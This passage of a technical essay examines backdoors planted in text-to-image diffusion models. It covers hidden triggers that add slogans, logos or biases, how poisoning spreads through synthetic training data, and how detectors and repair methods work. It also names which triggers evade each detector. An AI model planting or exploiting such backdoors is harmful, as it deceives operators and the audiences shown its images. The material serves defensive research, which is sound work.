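Even someone who notices a pattern may misjudge its cause. *AutoDebias* (2025) distinguishes natural biases, which generators learn from unbalanced training data, from biases that an attacker has planted. Operators already expect natural biases, so if a generator keeps drawing presidents as bald men in red ties, the obvious explanation is unbalanced training data, even if an attacker planted the pattern.

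### The operator's name on the picture

The operator of a backdoored generator is deceived along with the people who are shown its images, whereas ordinary fakery involves someone who knows the picture is false and has to persuade others to believe it.

A deceived publisher releases the altered picture under its own name, so readers have less reason to question it than if it came from an anonymous account. If somebody complains, the publisher looks up the prompt, finds an innocent request and replies in good faith that nobody altered the picture. Internal investigators are more likely to suspect the illustrator than the model.

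But a backdoor is poorly suited to most deceptions. Anyone who wants a false picture of a politician taking a bribe can make one with an untouched generator, check that it looks right and post it when it will do the most damage. An attacker with a backdoor has to wait until somebody types the trigger, and may never see the picture. The sceptics are therefore right about single, dramatic fakes. A backdoor makes more sense for someone who wants to make a small change, such as hidden advertising or a gradual political slant, to many pictures issued by organisations that would never knowingly agree to it.

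Cost is unlikely to stop such an attacker. Naseh and colleagues estimate that their attack costs $10 to $15. In the more detailed accounts of the earlier version, the estimate covers making the poisoned pictures and their captions, but not the computing time for training or the effort of getting anyone to adopt the model.

### Journalism

Many newsrooms restrict generated pictures, especially ones that could pass for photographs. Where editors enforce these restrictions, they largely prevent the most alarming case, publishing a false picture of a real event. A backdoor in an image generator also cannot change what a photographer's camera recorded.

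Illustrations for opinion columns, explainers and newsletters are more exposed, because nobody expects them to be records of fact. *Implicit Bias Injection Attacks against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a way to shift the emotional tone of Stable Diffusion's pictures while keeping their subject. The method adds a fixed direction to the vectors that represent the user's prompt, leaving the prompt itself and the model's trained weights unchanged. The same direction works for many different requests. A publication using a generator tampered with in this way might run slightly gloomier pictures for months without any single picture looking wrong.

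The researchers suggest that a bias like this could shape people's perceptions over time, but they measured only the images, not viewers' opinions. Naseh and colleagues likewise leave the effect on viewers' beliefs to future work. A publication that lets software choose and generate its thumbnails is most at risk, since it may have no restriction in place and no one reviewing the images.

### Advertising and design

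Banning generated pictures doesn't help an agency whose clients pay for them. A campaign may need hundreds of versions of one advertisement for different websites, and even designers who look closely at their work don't check every backpack in every version.

If a logo gets through, the agency may have to withdraw the campaign or answer a complaint from the trademark owner. If the attacker owns the logo, the client has paid to advertise the attacker's brand. Jang and colleagues suggest such advertising as the motive and cite the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to prefer things they have seen repeatedly. They did not test whether logos in generated pictures have that effect. An attacker would also take a considerable risk, because the logo identifies the company that benefits.

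### Forensic and medical images

The role of a text-to-image generator in forensic work is less obvious, since investigators compare, enhance and authenticate existing pictures. Even a diffusion model that no one has tampered with invents the missing characters when it fills in a blurred number plate, so the result would be poor evidence with or without a backdoor. Jha and colleagues do not describe a forensic procedure in which a backdoor would change the outcome.

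The most believable case is a likeness of a suspect, generated from a witness's description. The bias study suggests that a trigger in the description could change the suspect's apparent age or skin colour. The witness could object to the likeness, but might not remember the face well enough to correct it. Nobody appears to have tested this.

In medicine, a backdoored generator could mislead students by producing an X-ray with a sign of disease in the wrong place, though a radiologist who checked the teaching slides would have a good chance of catching it. The more serious risk is that a hospital or company trains diagnostic software on generated scans without a doctor looking at each one. A generated scan shows no real patient, so it cannot by itself cause a wrong diagnosis, but software trained on such scans could.

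### Synthetic images used to train other models

Developers train models on generated pictures when real ones are scarce, private or expensive to label. The prompt serves as the label, so a picture generated from the word "bicycle" can go straight into the folder of bicycles.

*Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025) describes how a backdoor could spread this way. The attacker trains a generator on poisoned images and releases it. A developer uses it to generate images of every class, and the images of one class carry the attacker's pattern. The prompt needs only to name that class, not include an unusual trigger word. The developer then trains a classifier on all the images, and the pattern, which was the generator's target, becomes the classifier's trigger. An attacker can later put the same pattern on a different object, hoping the classifier will assign it to the poisoned class.

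Earlier research gives good reason to think the last step can work. *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) recounts that researchers planted backdoors in classifiers through poisoned training pictures, in some cases with every label correct. A developer who checks that each folder of bicycles contains only bicycles would not find poisoned pictures that are correctly labeled.

*TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026) tests the whole route experimentally. The researchers generated datasets with backdoored diffusion models, trained ResNet-50 classifiers (a standard design) on them, and tested the classifiers on pictures with and without the pattern. In one version, the generator draws the requested class correctly but always adds a magenta patch, which is intended to make the classifier treat the patch as a sign of that class.

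Anyone who scrolled through the dataset would see the patch, though the researchers acknowledge that a real attacker could be more subtle. They also produced the pictures by inpainting, in which the model fills in part of an existing picture, rather than from a written prompt alone. Apparently no one has published an experiment that traces a subtle bias, triggered by ordinary words, from a text-to-image generator into a classifier.

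The yellow wall from the bias study gives an idea of what such a classifier would have to learn from. Suppose a photo library wants software that tags pictures of presidents by what they are doing. It generates 10,000 training pictures with the backdoored Stable Diffusion 2, and 1,000 of them show a president writing. Half of those have a yellow wall. When a prompt contained "president" without "writing", the backdoored model drew a yellow wall in 20.4 per cent of pictures, almost the same as the clean model's 19.4 per cent. The chance that a president in front of a yellow wall is writing is then

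$$\Pr(\text{writing}\mid\text{yellow wall}) = \frac{0.502 \times 1000}{0.502 \times 1000 + 0.204 \times 9000} \approx 0.21$$

With the clean generator, the same calculation gives 0.07, slightly below the tenth of all the pictures that show writing. The backdoor has therefore turned the wall from weak evidence against writing into fairly good evidence for it. The classifier can also use pens and paper, which are much better clues, so it may give the wall little weight. The calculation shows that the false connection is in the data, but only an experiment could show how much the classifier would use it.

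The library would have trouble noticing, because the total share of yellow walls rises only from about 19 to 23 per cent and each picture matches its label. If the library sets aside some of the generated pictures to test the classifier, the false connection holds in those too, so a classifier that relies on it could even score higher. A test on real photographs might show lower accuracy, but developers expect a drop when they move from generated pictures to real ones and would probably not suspect an attacker.

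The library's customers may therefore be the first people able to notice the problem, when they find that presidents in yellow rooms keep getting the wrong tag. By then the developer may have stopped using the generator, or forgotten which one it was. The false connection is now in the classifier's own weights, so repairing or deleting the generator would not help. The developer would have to find the affected pictures and retrain the classifier.

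A backdoor's effects can also pass from one generator to another. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned a second generator on unfiltered pictures from a poisoned one, and the second also produced the logo. A poisoned generator that put the logo in half its pictures affected the second generator about as much as a dataset with half its pictures altered. In their main experiment, a half-altered dataset led to the logo in only 25.6 per cent of the new model's images, so the logo would probably become rarer with each successive model. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different logos.

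The sceptic's objections are weakest for training data. Newsroom rules do not apply, and people seldom check each picture in a set of tens of thousands. A program that writes prompts by combining every occupation with every activity will eventually put "doctor" next to "reading", even if customers of an image service hardly ever do. An attacker could more simply publish a poisoned dataset, but that dataset would not change after its release, while a backdoored generator will make new poisoned pictures for every developer who uses it.

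## Can an operator tell whether a generator has a backdoor?

An operator who has a model's weights can often detect backdoors of a kind researchers have already studied. Ordinary testing, by typing prompts and looking at the pictures, will usually miss them.

### Why ordinary testing misses a backdoor

Suppose the publisher's technician tries out a downloaded generator on 1,000 varied prompts before the illustrators start using it. If the phrase "harvest festival" turns up in 1 of every 10,000 prompts that people write, the chance that the technician's list contains it is

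$$1 - 0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.095$$

So about nine times out of ten, the technician never sees the slogan and reports that the generator works well. Even if the phrase is on the list, somebody has to notice a few small words in the corner of one picture in a thousand.

Trying every possible trigger would take far too long. CLIP, the text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of about 49,000. That allows about 2.4 billion (49,000 × 49,000) ordered two-token triggers. Zhai, Li and colleagues timed a check that involves generating one picture at about 7.4 seconds on a single graphics card, in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*. At that speed, testing every two-token trigger with one picture each would take about 560 years. A third token raises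 the number of candidates to about 118 trillion, and some experimental backdoors use a whole sentence as the trigger.

The technician can shorten the search by focusing on words that the publisher's illustrators use often, such as the titles of its books. This is worth doing, but it will miss a trigger that is an invisible character or a phrase nobody thought to try, and the technician still has to recognise the target.

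Researchers have therefore looked for traces of a backdoor inside the model. Some methods scan the model before anyone uses it and classify the whole file as clean or not, so the publisher can reject a backdoored model. Others screen each prompt while the generator is running and flag any that seem to contain a trigger. The publisher can then keep using a model that may be compromised, but has to check every request.

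### Recovering a trigger from the model

The main technique for scanning is trigger inversion, which means reconstructing a likely trigger from the model's behaviour without having seen one. With a classifier, testers look for a small change to the input that pushes many different pictures into the same category. Diffusion models have no categories, so *Elijah* (An, Chou and colleagues, 2023) uses a different clue.

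They worked on models that make pictures from noise alone, without a prompt. In these models the attacker adds the trigger to the starting noise, as BadDiffusion did with its picture of eyeglasses. Ordinary starting noise averages zero, and the trigger moves that average. To make the backdoor work, the attacker has to train the model to carry the shift from one denoising step to the next until the target picture emerges. Elijah searches for a pattern that the model treats in this way:

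1. The software starts with a random pattern $\tau$ and adjusts it, little by little, to make the following quantity small:

$$\big\|\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[M(\epsilon+\tau,\,T)\big] - \lambda\tau\,\big\|$$

Here $\epsilon$ is random noise, $M$ is the network's estimate of the noise at the first denoising step $T$, and $\lambda$ is a constant, which An and colleagues set to 0.5. The estimates average about zero for ordinary noise. The quantity is small when adding $\tau$ shifts the average estimate in proportion to $\tau$, as a real trigger would.

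2. The software adds the recovered pattern to 16 samples of noise and generates 16 images.

3. It measures how much the images differ from one another, by averaging the distance between every pair:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_{i \neq j}\,\|x_i - x_j\|$$

An and colleagues call this the uniformity score, although a lower score means more uniform images. A backdoored model tends to produce 16 near-copies of the target. The software also measures how grainy the images are, because a clean model usually produces poor, grainy images when given a pattern unlike anything in its training.

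4. It compares the two measurements with those from known models. If the tester has only clean models for comparison, the software uses a threshold that 5 per cent of clean models would fail. If the tester also has some backdoored models, it trains a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) to tell the two groups apart.

An and colleagues tested Elijah on 151 clean and 296 backdoored models. The backdoors came from BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion, a later attack by the BadDiffusion team. The random forest classified 98 to 100 per cent of models correctly, depending on the attack and the type of model, even though its training examples came from attacks other than the one being tested. A threshold on the uniformity score alone classified 92 to 100 per cent correctly.

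The recovered pattern often looked different from the attacker's trigger, but it was still good enough for detection because a backdoor usually responds to a range of similar patterns and the tester needs only one that works. An and colleagues also tested two versions of an attack in which the attacker knows about Elijah and trains the model to hide the shift. The backdoor did not work in either version.

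Elijah can also repair a model once it has recovered a trigger. It keeps a frozen copy of the backdoored model and retrains the original until noise containing the trigger gives the same estimate as ordinary noise gives in the frozen copy. A second part of the training objective keeps the estimates for ordinary noise from changing. These two parts disabled the attacker's trigger within 20 updates, but a new search then found another pattern that still produced the target. Longer training might have disabled that pattern too, but with a loss of picture quality, so An and colleagues added the model's normal training objective as a third part. This worked equally well with a tenth of the original training pictures or the same number of pictures generated by the model itself.

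With all three parts, the attack success rate fell to zero for almost every type of model and by 96 per cent for the remaining one. The standard measure of picture quality worsened by 3 per cent on average. Simply fine-tuning on clean pictures left the backdoor working almost every time. Diff-Cleanse and Backdoor Sentinel also combine detection with removal.

These are excellent results on a narrow problem, since most of the models generated either 32-by-32-pixel images or small portraits. Truong and Le (2025), in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, report that Elijah does well with simple triggers such as a white square but often fails to recover more complex ones. They attribute these failures to Elijah's reliance on the first denoising step. Their own method, PureDiffusion, follows the shift through many steps and also uses the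 fact that a trigger makes different noise samples converge on the same image.

Neither method would help the publisher much, because the festival trigger is in the prompt and leaves no pattern in the starting noise to recover. Searching for trigger words is harder than searching for a noise pattern. Software can adjust noise by tiny amounts and measure whether each change brings it closer to the trigger, but there is nothing halfway between "harvest" and "parade" that a user could type. Zhai and colleagues add that a text-to-image generator has several components, any of which might hold the backdoor. Elijah's uniformity test would also work poorly on the festival backdoor, even if somebody adapted the search to words, because pictures of a street parade, a barn dance and a market stall differ greatly even when all three carry the slogan.

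### Triggers that take over the whole picture

For generators that take prompts, most of the research has focused on screening prompts for triggers. The earliest methods detect when a trigger has overridden the rest of the prompt.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *T2IShield*, looked at cross-attention maps, which plot each word's attention weights across the picture. (They are a different group from the one behind EvilEdit.) For an ordinary prompt such as "blonde man with glasses near beach", the map for "glasses" is bright around the eyes and the map for "beach" is bright in the background. When the prompt contained a trigger from Rickrolling or VillanDiffusion, the maps for all the words took on much the same shape. T2IShield measures how far the maps $M^{(i)}$ of the $L$ tokens spread out around their average $\bar{M}$:

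$$F = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\big\|M^{(i)} - \bar{M}\big\|_F$$

If $F$ falls below 2.5, the software treats the prompt as suspicious. A second version of T2IShield compares the structure of the maps in more detail, using a classifier trained on 3,000 clean and 3,000 triggered prompts.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the second version caught 86 per cent of Rickrolling's triggered prompts and 95 per cent of VillanDiffusion's. About 3 per cent of the alarms were false in the Rickrolling tests and 20 per cent in the VillanDiffusion tests. The calculation takes about a hundredth of a second, but it can run only after the generator has finished all its denoising steps.

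UFID, by Guan and colleagues, examines only finished pictures. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fine-grained Prompt Screening* that it relies on the idea that adding random phrases to a triggered prompt won't change the picture, because the trigger determines what appears. UFID generates four pictures for each prompt and measures how similar they are. If adding "with a purple umbrella" to "a village square at noon" doesn't change the picture, something other than the prompt is probably controlling the result. Zhai and colleagues timed UFID at 33 seconds per prompt, more than four times as long as generating a single picture.

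The festival backdoor would get past both methods. The slogan occupies one corner and the rest of the picture still follows the prompt, so the attention maps look normal and an added umbrella appears as requested. Zhai and colleagues confirmed this weakness by testing both detectors on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They measured the chance that a detector gives a random triggered prompt a more suspicious score than a random clean one, which would be 50 per cent for guessing. Against VillanDiffusion with a two-token trigger, T2IShield scored 98 per cent and UFID 99.9 per cent. Against EvilEdit, which swaps one object for another and leaves the background alone, T2IShield scored 58 per cent and UFID 43 per cent.

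### Words with too much influence

Later methods examine the effect of individual words. NaviT2I, the detector that Zhai and colleagues designed, blanks out one meaningful word at a time and records how much the activity inside the network changes. Removing a trigger should cause an unusually large change. But some ordinary words also matter more than others, so the software divides the change in activity by the change in the encoded prompt:

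$$V_k = \frac{\delta(c,\,c_k)}{\|\mathcal{T}(c) - \mathcal{T}(c_k)\|}$$

Here $c$ is the full prompt, $c_k$ is the prompt without its $k$-th meaningful word, $\delta$ is the average change in activity summed over the network's layers, and $\mathcal{T}$ is the text encoder. The prompt's score is its largest $V_k$ divided by the average of the $V_k$ values that remain after removing the top quarter. A high score means one word has far more influence than its meaning would explain.

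NaviT2I needs only the first denoising step for this. Zhai and colleagues found that the early steps largely determine what a picture will show. When they switched prompts partway through, the picture followed the earlier prompt, even if the later one was used for more steps. The test prompts had about six meaningful words each, so NaviT2I ran about seven single steps per prompt instead of the 50 needed to generate a picture, and finished in 1.2 seconds. On the same scale as before, it averaged 96 per cent over eight kinds of backdoor, compared with 78 per cent for the better version of T2IShield.

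Its weakest results were 86 per cent on EvilEdit and 90 per cent on a whole-sentence trigger, where blanking out one word removes only part of the trigger. Zhai and colleagues also tried to build a backdoor that responded to a biblical style of writing instead of a trigger word. It worked on only 28.5 per cent of prompts in that style and activated on 16 per cent of clean ones, so they did not count it as a successful attack.

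GrainPS, the method described in *Fine-grained Prompt Screening*, checks whether a word distorts the meaning of the words around it. It picks out the objects in a prompt and pairs each with every other word, then compares the pair's cross-attention keys and values with those of the object alone. In a clean model, "beautiful cat" and "cat" give nearly the same numbers, since a beautiful cat is still a cat. In a model that EvilEdit has altered to draw a zebra for "beautiful cat", the numbers differ widely.

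Harmless words can have the same effect. A motorcycle store is very different from other stores, so a naive comparison would flag "motorcycle" as a trigger. To correct for this, Xu and colleagues use BERT, a separate language model, to estimate how much each word should change the object's meaning. They set the threshold from 1,000 clean prompts and count a suspicious pair double when its two words are adjacent.

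On Stable Diffusion 1.4, GrainPS caught 91 per cent of triggered prompts on average, and 92 per cent of its alarms were correct. It caught 91 per cent of the prompts that triggered EvilEdit, while T2IShield caught 33 per cent and UFID 3 per cent. GrainPS also identifies the suspicious word, which helps investigators. But Xu and colleagues did not test it on backdoors that add a patch to the picture, as the festival backdoor does. A trigger that prints a slogan in the corner need not change what "square" or "village" means, so GrainPS might have nothing to detect.

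### Learning what normal generation looks like

All of these detectors look for a particular symptom, and an attack without that symptom can escape them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, start from clean prompts instead. Their detector, NDDL, learns how a picture normally develops from one denoising step to the next and raises an alarm when it develops differently. Setting it up and using it takes six steps:

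1. The operator runs the generator on clean prompts. At each step $t$ the software records the cross-attention weights, the half-finished latent and the network's estimate of the noise.

2. It condenses these records into a short list of numbers, $r_t$. Some describe how attention is shared among the words. Others describe how fast the latent is changing, or how the estimated noise divides between coarse shapes and fine detail.

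3. A small neural network, $G_\theta$, learns to predict how the list will change, which gives a forecast for the next step:

$$\hat{r}_{t+1} = r_t + G_\theta(r_t,\,t)$$

4. When a new prompt arrives, the software compares each forecast with what the generator actually did. The prediction error, averaged over the $d$ numbers in the list, is

$$E_t = \frac{1}{d}\,\|r_{t+1} - \hat{r}_{t+1}\|_2^2$$

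5. It averages the errors within short windows $W_i$ of five steps and takes the worst window as the prompt's score:

$$S(p) = \max_i \frac{1}{|W_i|}\sum_{t\in W_i} E_t$$

A disturbance that lasts for only a few steps would disappear in an average over the whole process.

6. It raises an alarm if the score exceeds $\mu + m\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of other clean prompts. The operator chooses $m$, and a larger value gives fewer alarms of both kinds.

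To find the trigger, the software replaces each word in turn with several nearly meaningless ones, such as "the" or "of", and calculates how far the score typically falls. A large fall means that the replaced word was part of the trigger.

Li and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why this should work. Suppose the forecasts for normal changes are never wrong by more than $\eta$, and a trigger disturbs a step by $\delta$. Then the error at that step is at most $\eta$ for a clean prompt and at least $\|\delta\| - \eta$ for a triggered one. These ranges cannot overlap if the size of the disturbance, $\|\delta\|$, is larger than $2\eta$. A trigger that causes a smaller disturbance may still be detectable, but the argument doesn't guarantee it.

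They tested NDDL on Stable Diffusion 1.5 against five attacks, with 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered prompts for each. They also ran the older detectors and STEDF, which Pan and colleagues published in 2026 together with the attack STEBA. The table gives the percentage of prompts each detector classified correctly.

| Attack | UFID | T2IShield | NaviT2I | STEDF | NDDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | 71.5 | 84.8 | 96.3 | 99.3 | 99.0 |
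| EvilEdit | 62.5 | 85.3 | 94.8 | 98.0 | 98.5 |
| MasqLoRA | 68.1 | 81.3 | 91.3 | 97.5 | 98.2 |
| Rickrolling | 62.0 | 85.5 | 88.0 | 96.2 | 98.2 |
| STEBA | 52.7 | 73.3 | 79.8 | 89.3 | 96.8 |

NDDL's advantage over STEDF is small except on STEBA. Its results on Stable Diffusion XL were similar, between 97.2 and 98.7 per cent. Li and colleagues tested only Rickrolling on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has a different internal design. NDDL classified 91.2 per cent of prompts correctly in that test, compared with 83.8 per cent for NaviT2I and 42.2 per cent for UFID.

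The older detectors scored very differently when different teams tested them. NaviT2I classified 94.8 per cent of EvilEdit prompts correctly in this experiment but 71.7 per cent in its designers' paper. The better version of T2IShield scored 50.8 per cent in that paper and 85.3 per cent here. The two teams used different versions of Stable Diffusion and took their prompts from different collections. An operator's own prompts will differ from both, so none of these percentages reliably predicts how well a detector would work for a publisher.

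NDDL has not yet been tested against an attack designed to evade it, since all five attacks are older than the detector. Li and colleagues also did not test it on the planted biases that Naseh and colleagues studied.

Collecting clean prompts could also be a problem, because the operator has to avoid the trigger without knowing what it is. This is easy if the trigger is an invisible character, because practically no real prompt contains one. But if the trigger is "4K, high quality", a collection of ordinary prompts will include it many times, and the software will learn the backdoor's behaviour as part of normal generation.

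### When most alarms are false

In most of these experiments, half of the prompts contained a trigger. In real use almost none would, so most alarms could be false even from a detector that was right 99 per cent of the time in testing.

Suppose 1 prompt in 10,000 contains a trigger, and the detector is right about 99 per cent of triggered prompts and 99 per cent of clean ones. Over a million prompts it produces the following:

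| | Prompts | Alarms | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| Clean | 999,900 | 9,999 | 989,901 |

The probability that an alarm is genuine is

$$\Pr(\text{trigger}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{99}{99 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.0098$$

or about 1 in 100. The detector has still been useful, because an alarm makes a trigger about 98 times more likely than it was before. But an employee who looked into the alarms one by one would find about a hundred harmless prompts for every triggered one.

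The figure of 99 per cent for clean prompts may also be too high. Li and colleagues report NDDL's overall accuracy but not its false alarm rate. Zhai and colleagues set NaviT2I's threshold at 1.2 standard deviations above the average clean score. If those scores follow a bell curve, as their method assumes, about 11.5 per cent of clean prompts would exceed the threshold, or about 115,000 false alarms in a million prompts. Raising the threshold to three standard deviations would cut this to about 1,350, but the detector would miss more triggers.

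At least half of the detector's alarms would be genuine only if it raised no more than about one false alarm per 10,000 clean prompts. A test on 1,000 clean prompts is too small to establish a rate that low. Even if the test produced no false alarms, the true rate could easily be 1 or 2 in 1,000.

The share of alarms that are true depends strongly on how common the trigger is. If the trigger is "4K, high quality" and one prompt in ten contains it, the same detector gives 99,000 true alarms and 9,000 false ones, so 92 per cent of alarms are true. If the generator has no backdoor, every alarm is false. The operator doesn't know which case applies, so a single alarm is weak evidence that the model is compromised.

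### What to do with an alarm

The simplest response is to refuse the prompt. In the example with a rare trigger, the operator would refuse about 1 per cent of requests, nearly all of them innocent. That would be acceptable for an in-house mood-board tool, but paying customers might object. A less disruptive option is to send suspicious prompts to a second generator from an unrelated source. Users would hardly notice, and a false alarm would cost only the price of one image from the second generator.

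T2IShield has a second check that can also reduce the number of alarms. The check splits the suspicious prompt in half, generates a picture from each half and keeps the half whose picture resembles the original. It repeats this until one token remains. If neither half reproduces the picture, it dismisses the alarm. Wang and colleagues consider this too slow to run on every prompt, but it is practical for 1 per cent of them. The check has the same weakness as the rest of T2IShield, and failed to locate the trigger at all when Xu and colleagues tried it on EvilEdit.

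If a second detector were also 99 per cent accurate and made its mistakes independently of the first, about 98 true alarms and 100 false ones would remain. Real detectors are unlikely to be that independent. T2IShield, GrainPS and NDDL all use cross-attention, for example, so an odd but harmless prompt could set off all three.

The most useful approach is probably to count how often each phrase sets off the detector. Most harmless phrases should do so about 1 per cent of the time. In the example, "harvest festival" appears in 100 prompts and sets it off in 99 of them, which is easy to notice even among 10,000 alarms. Detectors that locate the trigger make the counting easier. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, NDDL identified every token of a multi-token trigger in 98.5 per cent of triggered prompts, and every token of a sentence trigger in 89.2 per cent.

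The technician can then test the suspicious phrase. He writes 20 prompts that include "harvest festival", copies each one with "autumn fair" in place of the phrase, and generates both sets from the same starting noise. If the slogan appears in the first set and never in the second, the publisher has found a backdoor, or at least a link between the phrase and the slogan that needs explaining. Generating the 40 pictures takes about five minutes at the speed Zhai and colleagues measured. Detecting a planted bias takes more pictures, because a clean model also draws the feature sometimes.

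Counting works only with enough prompts. A small publisher that generates 5,000 pictures a month would see the trigger phrase about once every two months, along with 50 false alarms a month. The phrase could take a year to come up half a dozen times.

### Who can run these checks

The detectors differ in how much of the generator they need to see:

| Method | What it checks | Signal | Access needed |
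|---|---|---|---|
| Elijah | The model | Near-identical images from a recovered noise pattern | Weights |
| T2IShield | Each prompt | Attention maps that look alike | Attention maps from every denoising step |
| UFID | Each prompt | Pictures that stay the same when the prompt changes | Finished pictures only |
| NaviT2I | Each prompt | A word with outsized influence on the network | Internal activity in the first step |
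| GrainPS | Each prompt | A word that distorts the meaning of an object | Text encoder and cross-attention weights |
| NDDL | Each prompt | Errors in predicting the next step | Attention, latents and noise estimates during generation |

An operator that runs a downloaded copy of Stable Diffusion has all of this and could use any of the methods, although theoretical results show limits on what even full access can reveal. The operator also needs somebody who can install research code and choose a threshold, and may have to start again after moving to a newer generator. According to Zhai and colleagues, T2IShield cannot run on Stable Diffusion 3.5 because it needs attention maps from the older network design.

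Customers of a closed service receive only finished pictures, so UFID is the only one of these six methods they could use. It was the least accurate detector in the tests by Li and colleagues, and it did worse than chance on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Zhai and colleagues suggest this is because that model's pictures change a lot after any small change to the prompt, with or without a trigger. A customer would also have to pay for four pictures to check one, and any rewriting of prompts by the service would interfere with the comparison.

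These customers can still run the technician's test, with and without a phrase they already suspect. But they have no detector to find such a phrase, and they often cannot fix the starting noise so that only the phrase differs between runs. The provider could run any of the methods for them, but unless it publishes the results, they cannot know whether it does.

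## How are triggers removed, and how well does it work?

Suppose the publisher's technician has confirmed that "harvest festival" triggers the slogan. The safest response is to throw the model away and download a clean one. But if the publisher has spent months fine-tuning this model on its house style and no clean copy of that version exists, repairing the model would save that work.

Most repair methods rely on the fact that a backdoored model must still draw ordinary prompts properly to stay hidden. An operator who knows the trigger can remove it from a prompt and use the resulting image as the standard for correcting the triggered output. This requires neither the original training data nor a clean copy of the model.

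### Training the model on its own clean output

Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues built their method, Self-Knowledge Distillation with Cross-Attention Guidance (SKD-CAG), on this idea. In knowledge distillation, a "student" model learns to reproduce the output of a "teacher" model. In SKD-CAG, the teacher and the student are the same backdoored model. The teacher gets a clean prompt, such as "a majestic castle on a hill", and the student gets the same prompt with the trigger added. Training adjusts the student until it responds to the triggered prompt as the teacher responds to the clean one.

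The software compares the two responses in two ways. The prediction loss is the average squared difference between their noise estimates:

$$L_{\text{pred}} = \frac{1}{WHC}\sum_{i,j,k}\big(P_T(i,j,k) - P_S(i,j,k)\big)^2$$

$P_T$ and $P_S$ are the estimates from the teacher and the student, and $W$, $H$ and $C$ are the width, height and number of channels of those estimates. The attention loss does the same for the cross-attention maps of the prompt's $N$ tokens:

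$$L_{\text{attn}} = \frac{1}{NWH}\sum_{n}\sum_{i,j}\big(M_T^{n}(i,j) - M_S^{n}(i,j)\big)^2$$

Training reduces a weighted sum of the two:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{pred}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{attn}}$$

A weight of $\alpha = 0.5$ worked best. In a small test on 50 prompts, it removed the target from every picture, compared with 97 per cent of pictures at 0.3 and 90 per cent at 0.7. With $\alpha = 1$, which ignores the noise estimates, the backdoor survived in every picture.

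The attention loss has no teacher attention maps for the trigger words, because the clean prompt doesn't contain them. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues tried three substitutes for the missing maps. Random noise spreads the trigger's attention over the whole picture, while a black image reduces it to nothing. The third substitute puts random words in the trigger's place and uses their maps.

The tests all used Stable Diffusion 1.4, with the corner patch and the black-and-white style planted by BadT2I. After each repair, the model generated pictures from 100 random prompts containing the trigger, and people counted the clean ones. The tests also used CLIP-IQA, an automatic score for how good a picture looks, where higher is better.

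| Method | Patch: removal accuracy | Patch: CLIP-IQA | Style: removal accuracy | Style: CLIP-IQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 0.6496 | – | 0.7016 |
| Fine-tuning on clean pictures | 97% | 0.6735 | 81% | 0.6374 |
| Concept erasure | 20% | 0.5843 | 59% | 0.7139 |
| Distillation without attention maps | 97% | 0.6932 | 90% | 0.7046 |
| SKD-CAG, random noise | 100% | 0.6891 | 85% | 0.7135 |
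| SKD-CAG, black image | 98% | 0.7071 | 93% | 0.7162 |
| SKD-CAG, random words | 45% | 0.6677 | 76% | 0.7117 |

The best results, 100 per cent for the patch and 93 per cent for the style, come from different versions of the method. This matters little in practice because an operator who knows the trigger can look at the target before choosing a version. The black image is the better choice for an operator who wants a single setting. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues attribute the lower figures for style to its spread over the whole picture, whereas a patch sits in one place.

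The attention maps improved the best removal rates by only three percentage points. Their main benefit seems to be that the repaired model generates much the same castle as before, whereas distillation without them removed the patch but noticeably changed the rest of the picture. The evidence for this is a set of example pictures, and CLIP-IQA can't confirm it because a good-looking picture of a different castle would score just as well.

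Concept erasure, which other researchers developed to stop generators from producing things like nudity or an artist's style, worked badly. It compares the model's behaviour with and without a concept and steers the output away from that concept. When applied to the patch trigger, it blurred the whole picture and usually left the patch in place. The 20 per cent in the table was its best result. Half as much training gave 9 per cent, and 50 per cent more training gave 13 per cent.

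Fine-tuning worked surprisingly well, considering that EvilEdit's backdoor largely survived it. The difference is that this training paired clean pictures with prompts containing the trigger, so every example contradicted the backdoor. Ordinary fine-tuning on a house style rarely includes the trigger, so it leaves the backdoor in place. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues consider their version impractical because it needs the original, unpoisoned pictures, which an operator seldom has. Other captioned photographs might also work, but they did not test any.

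Detectors sometimes find only one word of a trigger phrase, so the operator may not know the whole trigger. The full patch trigger in these tests was "New Trigger". Training with "New" alone still gave 99 clean pictures out of 100, and training with "Trigger" alone gave 95. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one two-word trigger and one kind of target.

The festival backdoor would be harder to repair this way. SKD-CAG relies on the trigger adding nothing to the meaning of the prompt, which is true of an invisible character or a nonsense word. But if the technician deletes "harvest festival" from "a village square during the harvest festival", the teacher draws an ordinary village square. The student would then learn to leave out both the slogan and the festival. The technician could give the teacher "autumn fair" instead, which seems a natural fix, but the experiments did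 not include a substitution like this.

SKD-CAG also retrains only the image network, because BadT2I puts its backdoor there. It would probably work poorly against Rickrolling, whose altered text encoder gives the image network nearly the same input for a triggered prompt as for an ordinary request for the target. Training the network to draw boats for the triggered prompt would therefore also spoil ordinary requests for pictures of Rick Astley.

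### Correcting each picture

Jha and colleagues, from the same group, proposed a method called Spatial Attention Unlearning. It locates the part of the picture that the trigger affects and replaces that part with the clean version:

1. The software generates pictures from prompts with and without the trigger, records the latents, and averages each set. Subtracting the clean average $\mu_c$ from the triggered average $\mu_p$ isolates the trigger's effect:

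$$h_{\text{trigger}} = \mu_p - \mu_c$$

The size of this difference at each position gives a map of where the trigger acts.

2. For a new picture, the software measures how closely the latent at each position resembles the trigger's effect. This produces a similarity map.

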